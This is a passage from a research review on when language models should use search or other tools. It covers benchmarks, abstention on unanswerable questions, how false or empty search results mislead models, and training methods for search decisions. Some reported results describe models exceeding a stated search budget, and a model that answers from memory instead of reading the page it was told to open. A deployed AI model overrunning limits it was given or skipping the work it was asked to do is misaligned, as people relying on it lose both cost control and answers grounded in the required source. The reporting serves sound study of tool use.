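| Llama-3.2-3B | September 2024 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
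| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Four of the models hardly chose when to search, since three searched for at least 92% of entities and Mistral Small never searched. For the other three, we can compare their choices with searching at random for the same share of entities. Random searches would have raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.61 to about 0.66, but its own choices raised it to 0.72. Qwen3-30B-A3B would have scored 0.76 with random searches and scored 0.80 with its own choices. GPT-5.5 scored the same as it did without search, so its choices were no better than random.

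GPT-5.5 chose better on some of the other tasks.

| Task | Tool forbidden | Tool forced | GPT-5.5 chooses (share of questions with a call) | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' questions, with search | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 |
| Short questions, with search | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 |
| Word problems, with calculator | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 |
| Multiplying several numbers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 |
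| Squaring long numbers | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 |

On users' questions, GPT-5.5 did as well when it chose when to search as when it was forced to search, and it made a third as many searches. On the short questions, the scores imply that forced search corrected 11% of the answers and made 19% wrong. Searching on a random half of these questions would have lowered the score to about 0.61, but it stayed at 0.66 when GPT-5.5 chose when to search. The harm from forced search may come partly from the test's limit of 512 tokens per answer, which Wu and colleagues say may make tools look less useful than they are for models that reason at length.

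GPT-OSS-120B's decisions also helped on users' questions. Forced search lowered its score from 0.53 to 0.45, but choosing for itself raised it to 0.57.

Even a model that chooses better than chance can miss most of the useful searches. In a repeat of the entity task with Perplexity's search engine, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 144 entities, which improved its descriptions of 79 of them. Search would have improved 94 of the 356 descriptions it wrote from memory.

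#### When search helped and when it hurt

For GPT-OSS-120B, Wu and colleagues sorted the entity descriptions into three bands by their scores with and without search.

| Score without search | Low with search (up to 0.1) | Middle with search | High with search (0.9 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** (85 entities) | 13 | 57 | 15 |
| **Middle** (265) | 8 | 175 | 82 |
| **High** (150) | 3 | 45 | 102 |

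Search moved 44% of the low and middle descriptions into a higher band and 32% of the high ones into a lower one.

Some of this movement would occur even if search had no effect. A description that starts in the high or low band can change band in only one direction. GPT-4o may also misjudge claims, which adds errors to the scores. A second run without search would show how many descriptions change band by chance.

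#### Why the hindsight score is out of reach

Part of the hindsight score is luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question, with or without search, and the two results are independent. No way of deciding in advance whether to search could do better than 80%. But the best score in hindsight would be 96%, because at least one of the two answers will be right on that share of the questions. Search would also appear necessary on the 16% of questions where only the answer with search is right.

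GPT-5.5's hindsight score of 0.94 on the entity task is weak evidence that better search decisions would improve its answers much, because picking the better of two results can raise the score through luck alone. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 and 0.86 in the two conditions. If its answers were simply right or wrong, and luck in one condition were independent of luck in the other, the hindsight score would be 0.98. Unlike GPT-5.5, the open models ran without random sampling, which removes one source of luck but not the errors in scoring. Averaging several runs per condition before picking the better one would give a fairer ceiling.

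#### Searching on a budget

Wu and colleagues also told the models that each search had a price and that their budget for all 500 entities was $10,000. Most models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget, even when the prompt stated how many searches were left. When the models had to work that number out from the price and the searches already made, none stayed within budget.

The models were also poor at choosing the entities for which a search would help most. When only a few searches were allowed, some models happened to include the most useful one, but their choices matched the best ones less closely as the limit rose.

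### Estimating need and gain

A probe can rank questions by need, so Wu and colleagues tested whether one could replace the model's own decisions about when to search. For each open model, they trained three small neural networks on the activations at the last token of the question. The first predicted need, and the second predicted whether search would improve the answer. The third predicted the same thing as the second, but from activations recorded when the prompt included a description of the search tool.

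The table gives the average AUROC across the six open models, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the network predicted | Entities | Users' questions | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gain | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Gain, with the tool description | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Need was easier to predict than gain on all three tasks, though only slightly on two of them. A model's activations can reflect what it knows, but not what the search engine will return, which also affects gain. Adding a general description of the tool did not help, which makes sense because such a description doesn't specify which snippets will come back for a particular question.

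Gain is also harder to measure than need, because a gain label depends on the difference between two scores, each with its own errors, while a need label depends on only one score. Some of the labels used to train the gain networks were therefore probably wrong.

The need estimator improved most models' results when searches were limited. When models could search for at most 40% of the entities, it raised Gemma 3's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Mistral Small's from 0.70 to 0.75, but made no difference for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison favours the estimator because it could rank all 500 entities before any searches were used, while the models took the entities in order and their searches counted only until they reached the limit. Gemma 3 requested a search for nearly every entity, so its searches went to whichever entities came first.

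Without a budget, following the estimator sometimes made results worse. GPT-OSS-120B searched on 68% of users' questions instead of 38%, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The model needed help on many of those questions, but searching tended to make its answers worse. Mistral Small's score on the word problems fell from 0.51 to 0.43 when the estimator sent more of them to a calculator, which the model used badly.

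### Questions that no search can answer

Models should abstain from answering some questions, no matter how many searches they make. Xie and colleagues built OverSearchQA to test this. Half of its 1,188 questions are unanswerable: 146 have no known answer, 192 have a false premise and 256 lack a necessary detail. The researchers paired these with answerable questions of similar wording and length, so that models could not tell them apart by style.

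One study tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi K2. Each model could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question and received three short passages per search. On average, search made the models more accurate on answerable questions but lowered the rate at which they correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones by seven percentage points.

One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for most of the fall in abstention. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the rates of the other eight models fell by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. Kimi K2 improved slightly. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses and agreed with a human on 84 of 100 unanswerable questions, so a difference of two or three points is hard to interpret. Most of the models answered about half of the unanswerable questions even without search, which is a more serious weakness.

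Models did worst when a question left out a necessary detail. They abstained correctly on 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it. One example is "Who was playing when the shooting started?" Without search, Llama-3.2-3B asked which shooting the user meant. After one search, it described the 2004 shooting at a concert in Columbus, Ohio.

#### Tokens per correctness

Xie and colleagues measure the tokens a model uses per correct response, which they call *tokens per correctness*. They count a token read as a quarter of a token written, and a search as 500 tokens.

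Tokens per correctness is the total token count divided by the number of correct responses. A correct response is a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once on each of 100 questions. With tokens read counted at a quarter and each search counted as 500 tokens, each question comes to 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000 tokens. If 60 responses are correct, tokens per correctness is 100,000 / 60, or about 1,667.

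Counting one search as 500 output tokens probably understates its cost for cheap models. At the prices Xie and colleagues cite, $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per 1,000 searches, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million tokens.

A model can use more tokens per correct response and still be right more often, so a rise in that ratio does not prove over-search. The clearest evidence of over-search comes from limiting how many searches o4-mini could make.

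| Maximum searches | Correct responses | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Allowing more than three searches roughly doubled the cost per correct response without improving accuracy.

In another test, Xie and colleagues took six models' correct responses and looked for the fewest searches that would have been enough. They removed searches one at a time, starting from the last, and made the model answer with what was left. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but only about one extra search for every four questions. The minimum can be known only in hindsight, because it counts any early answer that happened to be right.

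#### Reasoning effort, poor sources and earlier questions

Xie and colleagues varied three conditions that might affect over-search.

When o4-mini moved from low to high reasoning effort, its tokens per correctness nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose by only 0.5 points (three questions), and its correct abstentions fell by only 1.2 points (seven questions). The increase in tokens also includes longer reasoning, so it does not show that the model searched more.

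**Poor sources.** The researchers gave six models different collections to search.

| Source | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 copy | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| General web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

With general web text, which gave poor results, the models searched much more but were nearly as accurate. With live web search, they were most accurate and abstained least often, perhaps because the web has something resembling an answer to almost any question.

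GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on the last question of a conversation when the earlier questions were answerable. When they were unanswerable, it abstained about as often as before, or slightly more. The number of tokens used per correct response rose with conversation length in every case, but part of that rise may come from processing the earlier turns again.

Xie and colleagues found that a short instruction telling the six models that a question might be unanswerable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Tokens per correctness fell from 733 to 555. Adding examples of good abstentions raised the abstention rate to 63.4%, while adding made-up documents that explained why an answer was unavailable raised it only to 53.8%.

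### How a search can make an answer worse

Models often fail to ignore a bad search result, and the way they fail depends on what comes back.

#### A result can change the question

When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B what it knew about "Sky Blue", the model described the colour, and every claim was correct. A search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club known as the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The model then wrote about the two clubs, and its score fell to 0.58.

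The fall is partly due to the scoring, because general statements about a calming colour are easier to get right than dates and match results. But the search also changed the subject of the answer, so a user who wanted to know about the colour would have received a worse one.

A search can also cause a model to miss a false premise. In a test by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini correctly replied that cotton rats don't eat dragons because dragons are mythical. After a search returned pages about lizards called water dragons, the model named two kinds that might eat a cotton rat.

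#### Wrong text can displace a correct memory

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested how easily a false passage overrides what a model knows. For each of 3,629 questions about dated news events, they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write three passages: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer and one containing no answer. They also asked each model every question without a passage to see what it could answer from memory.

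The main comparison used two prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. The checking prompt told the model to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from the passage or abstain.

The table covers 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training cutoffs.

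| Model | Released | Gave the false answer, neutral prompt | Gave the false answer, checking prompt | Right with a true passage, neutral prompt | Right with a true passage, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
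| o4-mini | April 2025 | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |

The checking prompt made every model worse with both kinds of passage. For example, one question was which caucus two members of the US Congress tried to form in April 2021. With the neutral prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" with either passage. With the checking prompt, it answered "Freedom First Caucus" when given the false passage, which contained that name, and abstained when given the true one.

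Checking a passage for consistency can't expose a well-written falsehood. The model would have to compare the passage with something else, such as its own memory, but the checking prompt includes an instruction to answer from the passage. Lai and Huang used 902 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs to separate the effect of checking from the effect of favouring the passage. Telling o4-mini only to favour the passage raised its rate of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%. With the checking prompt, the rate was 95.6%. So the instruction to favour the passage caused the increase, and checking reduced it slightly.

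A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the models to favour their own knowledge prevented most of the errors that false passages had caused on the older events. Under the checking prompt, GPT-5.1 had switched from a right answer to the false one on 552 questions. With the warning, it answered 546 of them correctly. When the passages were true, the warning changed each of the five models' accuracy by less than one point.

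This result does not justify favouring memory in general, because the older questions concern past events, whose answers seldom change. When facts do change, a model that favours its memory would be more likely to repeat an outdated answer, as many models did with Vietnam's provinces. On the 902 newer questions, the warning lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 2.5 points when the passages were true.

These rates also don't measure how often search misleads models in practice. Lai and Huang gave models a single passage without a source, and they wrote the false passages to be convincing. A real search usually returns several results with their sources, and most of the results are not deliberately false. In Kale's test, real searches turned about one in seven of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers into wrong ones.

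#### An empty result can make a model drop a right answer

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models from April 2025 with and without a set of tools for searching the web, running code and reading files. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that often require outside information, the tools raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 4.8% to 15.2%. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the tools lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 44.9% to 39.9% and the larger Qwen3-32B's from 53.5% to 47.0%.

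Żywot and colleagues examined individual cases and found that a search sometimes returned a wrong value, which the model used in place of the correct one it had in memory. In other cases the search found nothing, and the model said it didn't have enough information, although it had answered correctly without tools. They don't count how often each happened, and the fall for Qwen3-8B amounts to only about ten questions.

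When a search finds nothing, that is often weak evidence about whether the model's memory is right. Suppose a model is 70% sure of an obscure fact, and a search for such facts finds nothing 90% of the time, whether or not the model's answer is correct. After an empty result, the model should still be 70% sure. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should give its answer. An empty result should lower its confidence only if a correct answer would have been easy to find.

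Having tools lowered the score of the larger model, Qwen3-32B, by less when it reasoned before using them. With reasoning on, it scored 61.1% without tools and 60.1% with them. Qwen3-8B's score still fell by 4.5 points with tools.

#### A familiar topic can tempt a model to skip the reading

A model can also retrieve too little because it already has an answer from memory. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024, using a collection of numbered pages instead of the web. The model had to open the page containing the entry for a given key and submit the text it found there. An index showed which page covered which keys.

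When the entries were random strings of letters, the model typically opened one page and submitted the right string at least 94% of the time. It also followed the procedure when the entries were numbers it could have guessed, such as "Item 247: 247". But when the entries were sentences about familiar encyclopedia topics, it often wrote an answer from memory instead of opening the page. In some attempts, it used many tokens because it kept generating answers without reading.

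Mainen concludes that the model is more likely to skip reading the page when the content is familiar. The task makes this easy to detect because only the exact sentence on the page counts as correct. In ordinary use, an answer from memory on a familiar topic would often be right, but the risk of error is greatest when a familiar fact has changed.

Mainen proposes that language models build an index, which requires understanding the content, and that ordinary software do the lookup. A chatbot's software could similarly fetch a page without waiting for the model to ask for it. The model would still have to decide how much to trust the page, and in the tests with false passages, that decision depended heavily on the model's instructions.

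## Training on examples of when to search

Instructions can change how often a model searches, but they do little to improve its choice of which questions to search for. Developers can also train that choice through *supervised fine-tuning*. They collect example texts, some with a search call and some with an answer from memory, and adjust the model's weights to make those texts more probable. The difficult part is choosing each example's *label*, which is whether the model should search. Labels can come from ordinary text, a stronger model, the list of available tools or the trained model's own results.

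### Labels from ordinary text

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way to label web pages automatically. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and built the training data in four steps:

1. GPT-J, with a few examples in its prompt, proposes places on a page where a tool call might help, and writes the calls.
2. Software runs each call and records the result.
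3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the text that follows easier to predict.
4. GPT-J trains on the pages with the surviving calls written into them.

The filter uses the model's *loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. It covers the next five tokens and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The filter keeps a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

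Here L⁺ is the loss when the model has read the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. Using the lower loss stops a call from passing just because the query hints at the answer. The researchers chose the margin τ separately for each tool.

In one example, a question-answering tool gave the length of the Nile just before the page stated it, and the loss fell by 2.08, as it would if the next tokens became about eight times as probable. Raising the margin from 0.5 to 2 cut the number of examples with a Wikipedia search from 207,241 to 13,944.

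The filter measures how much a call helps GPT-J in particular, because a fact the model already predicts well leaves little loss to remove. But it ignores how much computation the call takes, and it lets some useless results through. A search for "Fast train success" returned text about a pop song and still lowered the loss by 0.92.

The trained model could tell to some extent when it needed help. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, it called a tool for 40% of the statements. It completed 44% of the others correctly, compared with 35% of all statements when it could not use tools. For the main results, however, Schick and colleagues made the model start a call whenever a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. It then used a tool on 98% of the statements, and accuracy across all statements rose from 47.8% to 53.5%. The main results therefore show the benefit of using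 a tool nearly every time and provide little evidence of how well the model chooses when to use one.

The researchers did not test Toolformer on facts from after GPT-J's training cutoff. The closest test used facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, where Toolformer scored 16.3% and GPT-J 13.7%. The researchers describe many names in that test as rare but report no separate score for questions about them.

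*Search From the Start* (2026) includes search queries and results in the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It compares models trained this way with ordinary ones on how well they keep to the evidence. The tests include FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, but none specifically on rare facts. After fine-tuning on search examples, both kinds of model perform about equally well.

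### Labels from a stronger model

Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the model a special token that triggers retrieval. GPT-4 judged whether looking something up would help with each request in a sample. A smaller model learned to imitate those judgements and then labelled about 150,000 examples for training the final models. Developers can make retrieval more or less frequent by changing how probable the token must be to trigger it. Asai and colleagues tested the models on rare facts, using PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 monthly page views. They did not test facts from after the models' training cutoff.

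*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to break each training question into steps, mark which steps needed a tool and write a reason for each decision. In the paper's example, a model asked about the newest chip from Tim Cook's company can recall which company Cook runs, because that changes slowly, but should look up the chip, because that changes fast. GPT-4o based its decisions partly on information in the source datasets. People checked 5% of the output and approved over 95% of that sample.

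These labels reflect what language models in general find difficult, regardless of whether the model being trained could answer correctly. The table shows results on 100 questions adapted from FreshQA for models with tools, before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 64% | 1.67 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% → 67% | 2.05 → 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% → 66% | 2.08 → 1.01 |

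The researchers consider one call per question close to ideal. But they had discarded every question that needed only memory or only tools, so each remaining question contained something to look up. A model could do well by always searching once, so the test doesn't measure whether it would recognise a question that needs no search.

*SMART* also includes a small test on MINTQA, a benchmark of new and rare facts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%, while its tool calls fell from 4.0 to 1.1 per question. The percentages fit a set of 97 questions, with right answers rising from 16 to 29. The result does not separate new facts from rare ones, and the researchers name rare knowledge as a gap in their training data.

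After training, Llama-3.1-8B still made many unnecessary tool calls. The share of school-level arithmetic problems that it could solve alone but used a tool for anyway fell from 66% to 38%. On harder mathematics problems, the share stayed at 35%.

### Why another model's labels teach the wrong boundary

A label that tells a model to search or to answer from memory can be right for one model and wrong for another. Suppose a large model has a 95% chance of recalling who directed a film, and a small one has a 20% chance. The large model produces an example that gives the name from memory. If the small model trains on that example, it learns to name a director whether or not it knows one. When a strong model trains on a weak model's examples, it learns to look up facts it already knows.

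The first problem is that a small model trained on a larger model's examples can search too little. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on successful attempts by Qwen3-32B. Both models had a search tool, and the attempts came from 18,000 HotpotQA questions. The large model made 3.02 searches per question, and the small one made only 1.89 after training, although it knew much less. The small model's score rose from 42.3 to 47.9, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words, while the large model scored 60.3.

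The researchers then kept only the attempts in which the large model had looked up everything it used, and removed those with phrases such as "I remember". After training on these, the small model made 2.47 searches per question and scored 57.6. On Bamboogle, another set of questions that combine several facts, the stricter examples raised its score from 53.2 to 70.6. They made almost no difference on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, where the two versions scored 10.1 and 10.0.

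Liu and colleagues also tested whether a small model could safely skip some searches. They used a probe to find the 5% of search queries the model was most confident about, and had it answer those from memory. Its score fell by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the large model. They conclude that small models should always search. However, the small models had just gone through training that discouraged answering from memory, which may have made them worse at it. None of the tests separated rare subjects from popular ones, or post-cutoff facts from older ones.

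Using the student's own attempts can reduce the mismatch. *BOUND* (2026) pairs a good next step with a bad one at points in a student model's attempts. For example, the good step may be to stop and answer from the evidence already found, and the bad one to run another search. The final training set has 2,424 such pairs from 983 questions. *BOUND* includes BrowseComp-Plus in its tests, which therefore cover obscure facts, but it does not separately test facts from after the model's training cutoff.

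### Labels from the available tools

In some cases, the right decision doesn't depend on what the model knows, so the correct label for a training example is the same for every model. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) contains examples in which a model should call a tool, ask the user for missing details or admit that it can't answer with the tools it has. For instance, if a user asks for students' grades and the only tool is a database of names and ID numbers, the model should say that it can't find the grades.

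The researchers trained models with *preference optimisation*, which takes pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which only shows a model what to do, this also shows it what to avoid, such as inventing the grades or calling a tool that doesn't exist.

With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Mistral family scored 8.6 points higher in accuracy on the benchmark than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. On questions from another benchmark where no tool was suitable, the model correctly made no call 87.1% of the time. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 56.0%, but it is a different model, so training may explain only part of the difference.

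These examples would do little to help a model choose between memory and search, because a search engine accepts almost any factual question and the model can't decide by checking whether the tool fits the question. Ross and colleagues did not specifically test rare facts or facts from after the model's training cutoff.

### Labels from the model's own results

Developers can find out what a particular model knows by asking it questions and checking its answers. Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used this idea to train models to abstain. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers first find the questions the model answers wrongly, then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to those and give the correct answer to the others.

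Zhang and colleagues report that the trained models got better at answering questions they knew the answers to and declining the rest, even on types of questions absent from their training. The researchers did not test rare or post-cutoff facts separately.

A developer could use the same data to train search decisions by replacing "I don't know" with a search call. But a wrong answer from memory shows only that the model needs the information, not that a search would find it. The model would learn to search for the name of the medieval miller's wife, even though a search would probably not find it.

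#### Counterfactual routing

Kim (2026), in *When Should LLMs Search?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes gain into account as well. The method turns the forbidden and forced searches that researchers use for measurement into training data:

1. The model answers a question without search, and a judge marks whether it succeeded. If the question is ambiguous, such as one about the capital of Georgia, asking which Georgia the user means can count as success.
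2. The model answers the same question with search forced, and the judge marks that answer too.
3. The question gets the label "no search" if the model succeeded without search, "search" if it succeeded only with search, and "unsolved" if it failed both times.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to make the labelled choice as its first action.
5. Preference optimisation then refines the boundary between searching and answering directly.

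Kim scores the model's choices with *macro-F1*. The F1 score for a label combines the share of cases with that label that the model labels correctly and the share of its uses of that label that are correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores across labels, and a perfect score is 1. Training raised macro-F1 from 0.708 to 0.824 for Gemma E2B and from 0.705 to 0.837 for Qwen3.5-4B.

The two models started with nearly the same score but improved in different ways. Gemma mainly learned to stop over-searching, while Qwen mainly learned to stop under-searching. A general instruction to search less might have helped Gemma and harmed Qwen. According to Kim, the improvement came from better choices on individual questions rather than a change in the overall search rate.

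These scores measure agreement with labels from the same procedure, not how much the final answers improved. If each label depends on one run with search and one without, luck can also affect the labels, as it does scores computed in hindsight.

The unsolved questions are also a problem, because the model gets them wrong whether or not it searches. *When Should LLMs Search?* attributes these failures to several causes, including limited model ability, too few searches and poor use of the evidence, so better search decisions alone would not fix them.

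Kim gives a rare fact, the occupation of the writer Lothrop Stoddard, as an example of when search helps. But the macro-F1 scores combine all eligible questions, so they do not show how well the method works on rare or post-cutoff facts.

### Training a model to know less

Another approach is to remove most of the model's factual memory so that it is less likely to answer from memory. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names in the pretraining text with placeholders. A sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace might begin "Person74 was born in", so the model can learn how such sentences work without learning where Obama was born. Dates and numbers stay in the text. When the model is used, software replaces the names in the question and any retrieved text in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

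The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether their training text contained real names. In one test, the models could search Wikipedia or answer directly. If they searched, they had to use the results or abstain. The table gives results for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens. In the FEVER benchmark, models judge whether claims are true.

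| Test | Model | Score | Searched | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 38.2 | 41% | 21.5% |
| | Knowledgeless | 44.9 | 56% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 55.8 | 38% | 18.7% |
| | Knowledgeless | 61.7 | 49% | 11.4% |
| FEVER | Ordinary | 80.6 | 34% | 14.9% |
| | Knowledgeless | 84.8 | 47% | 8.6% |

The knowledgeless model searched more and gave fewer unsupported answers, but it still searched on only about half the questions. A model that remembers almost no facts should search on nearly all of them. On TriviaQA, it scored 61.7 while searching on 49% of the questions. Even if every search led to a right answer, it must have got at least about a quarter of the other questions right without searching, which suggests that it had more factual memory than its name implies. It may have learned some answers during fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training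 questions.

The main drawback is the loss of recall. The researchers measured it by varying how many of the detected names they replaced. The figures below come from a different version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and are averages over several tests.

| Training | Questions with a supporting text | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half the names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
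| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Real names, then a second stage with names replaced | 46.8 | 28.5 |

The version in the last row looks like the best compromise. It gets about three quarters of the improvement in reading and keeps most of the recall, but the tests of search decisions did not include it, so it is unclear whether it would also search more when it needs to.

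Removing memory also leaves a model with little to check a false page against. In the tests with false passages, some models avoided errors by trusting what they already knew. A model without that knowledge would be of little use when a search fails. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may do better when good evidence is unavailable. They did not separately test rare facts or facts from after the training cutoff, and their largest model had 3 billion parameters.

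### How labels go stale

Labels based on a model's own answers describe what it knew before training, and training changes what it knows. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions, 600 labelled "no search" and 400 labelled "search". The examples contain the correct answers, and after several passes through them the model has memorised 100 of the answers it used to look up and forgotten 30 of the others. Now 130 labels are wrong. The 100 outdated "search" labels push the model towards over-search, and the 30 outdated "no search" labels push it towards under-search.

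Forgetting of this kind is a known risk. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model on questions and answers, varying how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the ones that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, it made more errors on facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of this harm. The researchers sorted facts by whether the model knew them, so they did not specifically test rare or post-cutoff facts.

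This is another reason to be careful with a stronger model's examples. If the stronger model answers from memory with facts the student doesn't know, training on those answers can teach the student to guess and also make its existing knowledge less reliable. Examples in which the answer follows a search result should be safer, because the student can learn to take the answer from the text it has just read.

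Developers can reduce staleness by retesting the model after training and replacing the labels that no longer fit. The knowledgeless project used a related method to train models to abstain. The researchers split the training data into two parts, fine-tuned each model on the first, and tested the partly trained model on the second. Wherever it was wrong, they changed the target to "I don't know the answer", and they then trained it on the second part with the new targets.

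Across five ordinary models, 53% of attempted answers were then right, compared with 42% with a simple confidence threshold. But the models also declined to answer more often, and recall fell from 25% to 20%. The second round of training could still change what a model knew and make even these labels outdated. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem further by scoring new attempts from the current model throughout training.

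Labels also go out of date. A "no search" label on a question about who holds an office becomes wrong when someone new takes office, even if the model's weights have not changed. Retesting the model won't reveal this unless the developer also updates the answer key. Labels based on the type of fact, like those in SMART, last longer, because it is always worth checking who holds an office.

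## Training with rewards for correct answers and fewer searches

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels showing when to search. The developer supplies questions, correct answers and a scoring formula. The current version of the model attempts each question, and the formula scores each complete attempt, or *rollout*. Depending on the formula, the model can learn to search selectively, search every time or stop searching.

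### How group-relative training works

Most of the methods below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same question. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, set out the mathematics. In plain steps:

1. The model attempts one question several times, with some randomness, so some rollouts may search while others answer from memory.
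2. The formula gives each rollout a reward.
3. Software turns each reward into an *advantage*, which shows how the rollout did compared with the rest of its group.
4. Training makes the text of rollouts with positive advantages more probable and the text of those with negative advantages less probable.

The advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An older method, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), trains a second model to predict rewards and compares each rollout's reward with the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. Both methods limit how far a single update can move the language model. The updates train it only on text it wrote, including its search queries, and not on the pages a search returns.

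### Why rewarding correctness alone leads to over-search

Search-R1, which Bowen Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a rollout 1 point if its final answer matches the right one and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model attempts the arms treaty question four times, searches in two of the rollouts and is right in all four. Every reward is 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The reward doesn't include the time or money spent on the two searches.

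On the metal price question, rollouts that search usually earn higher rewards, so training makes searching more likely. The same weights handle both questions, so the model can start searching more on the first one too. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SAAS* when they trained a model on correctness alone. By step 50, the model searched in almost every rollout. The share of searches made after it had already found enough evidence kept rising, to about half.

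The choice of training questions can make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists being hard to answer from memory as a requirement for training questions. That makes sense for teaching a model how to search, but a model trained only on such questions never gets one it should answer without searching.

Models trained with correctness rewards can search too little as well as too much. *Search Wisely* examined single steps of longer tasks in two similar models with 7 billion parameters each, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. Search-R1 could have answered without searching in 27.7% of the steps where it searched, and R1-Searcher in 20.2%. Of the steps where they did not search, 34% of Search-R1's and 63% of R1-Searcher's contained errors, though searching would not have fixed all of them.

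#### A shared test with an old encyclopedia

Later experiments also reuse parts of Search-R1's setup. Search-R1 is trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and it searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The usual tests are seven sets of factual questions, including PopQA. SAAS and SOAR, described below, use the same training questions and the same year's Wikipedia. *Search Wisely* starts with Search-R1 itself and trains it further.

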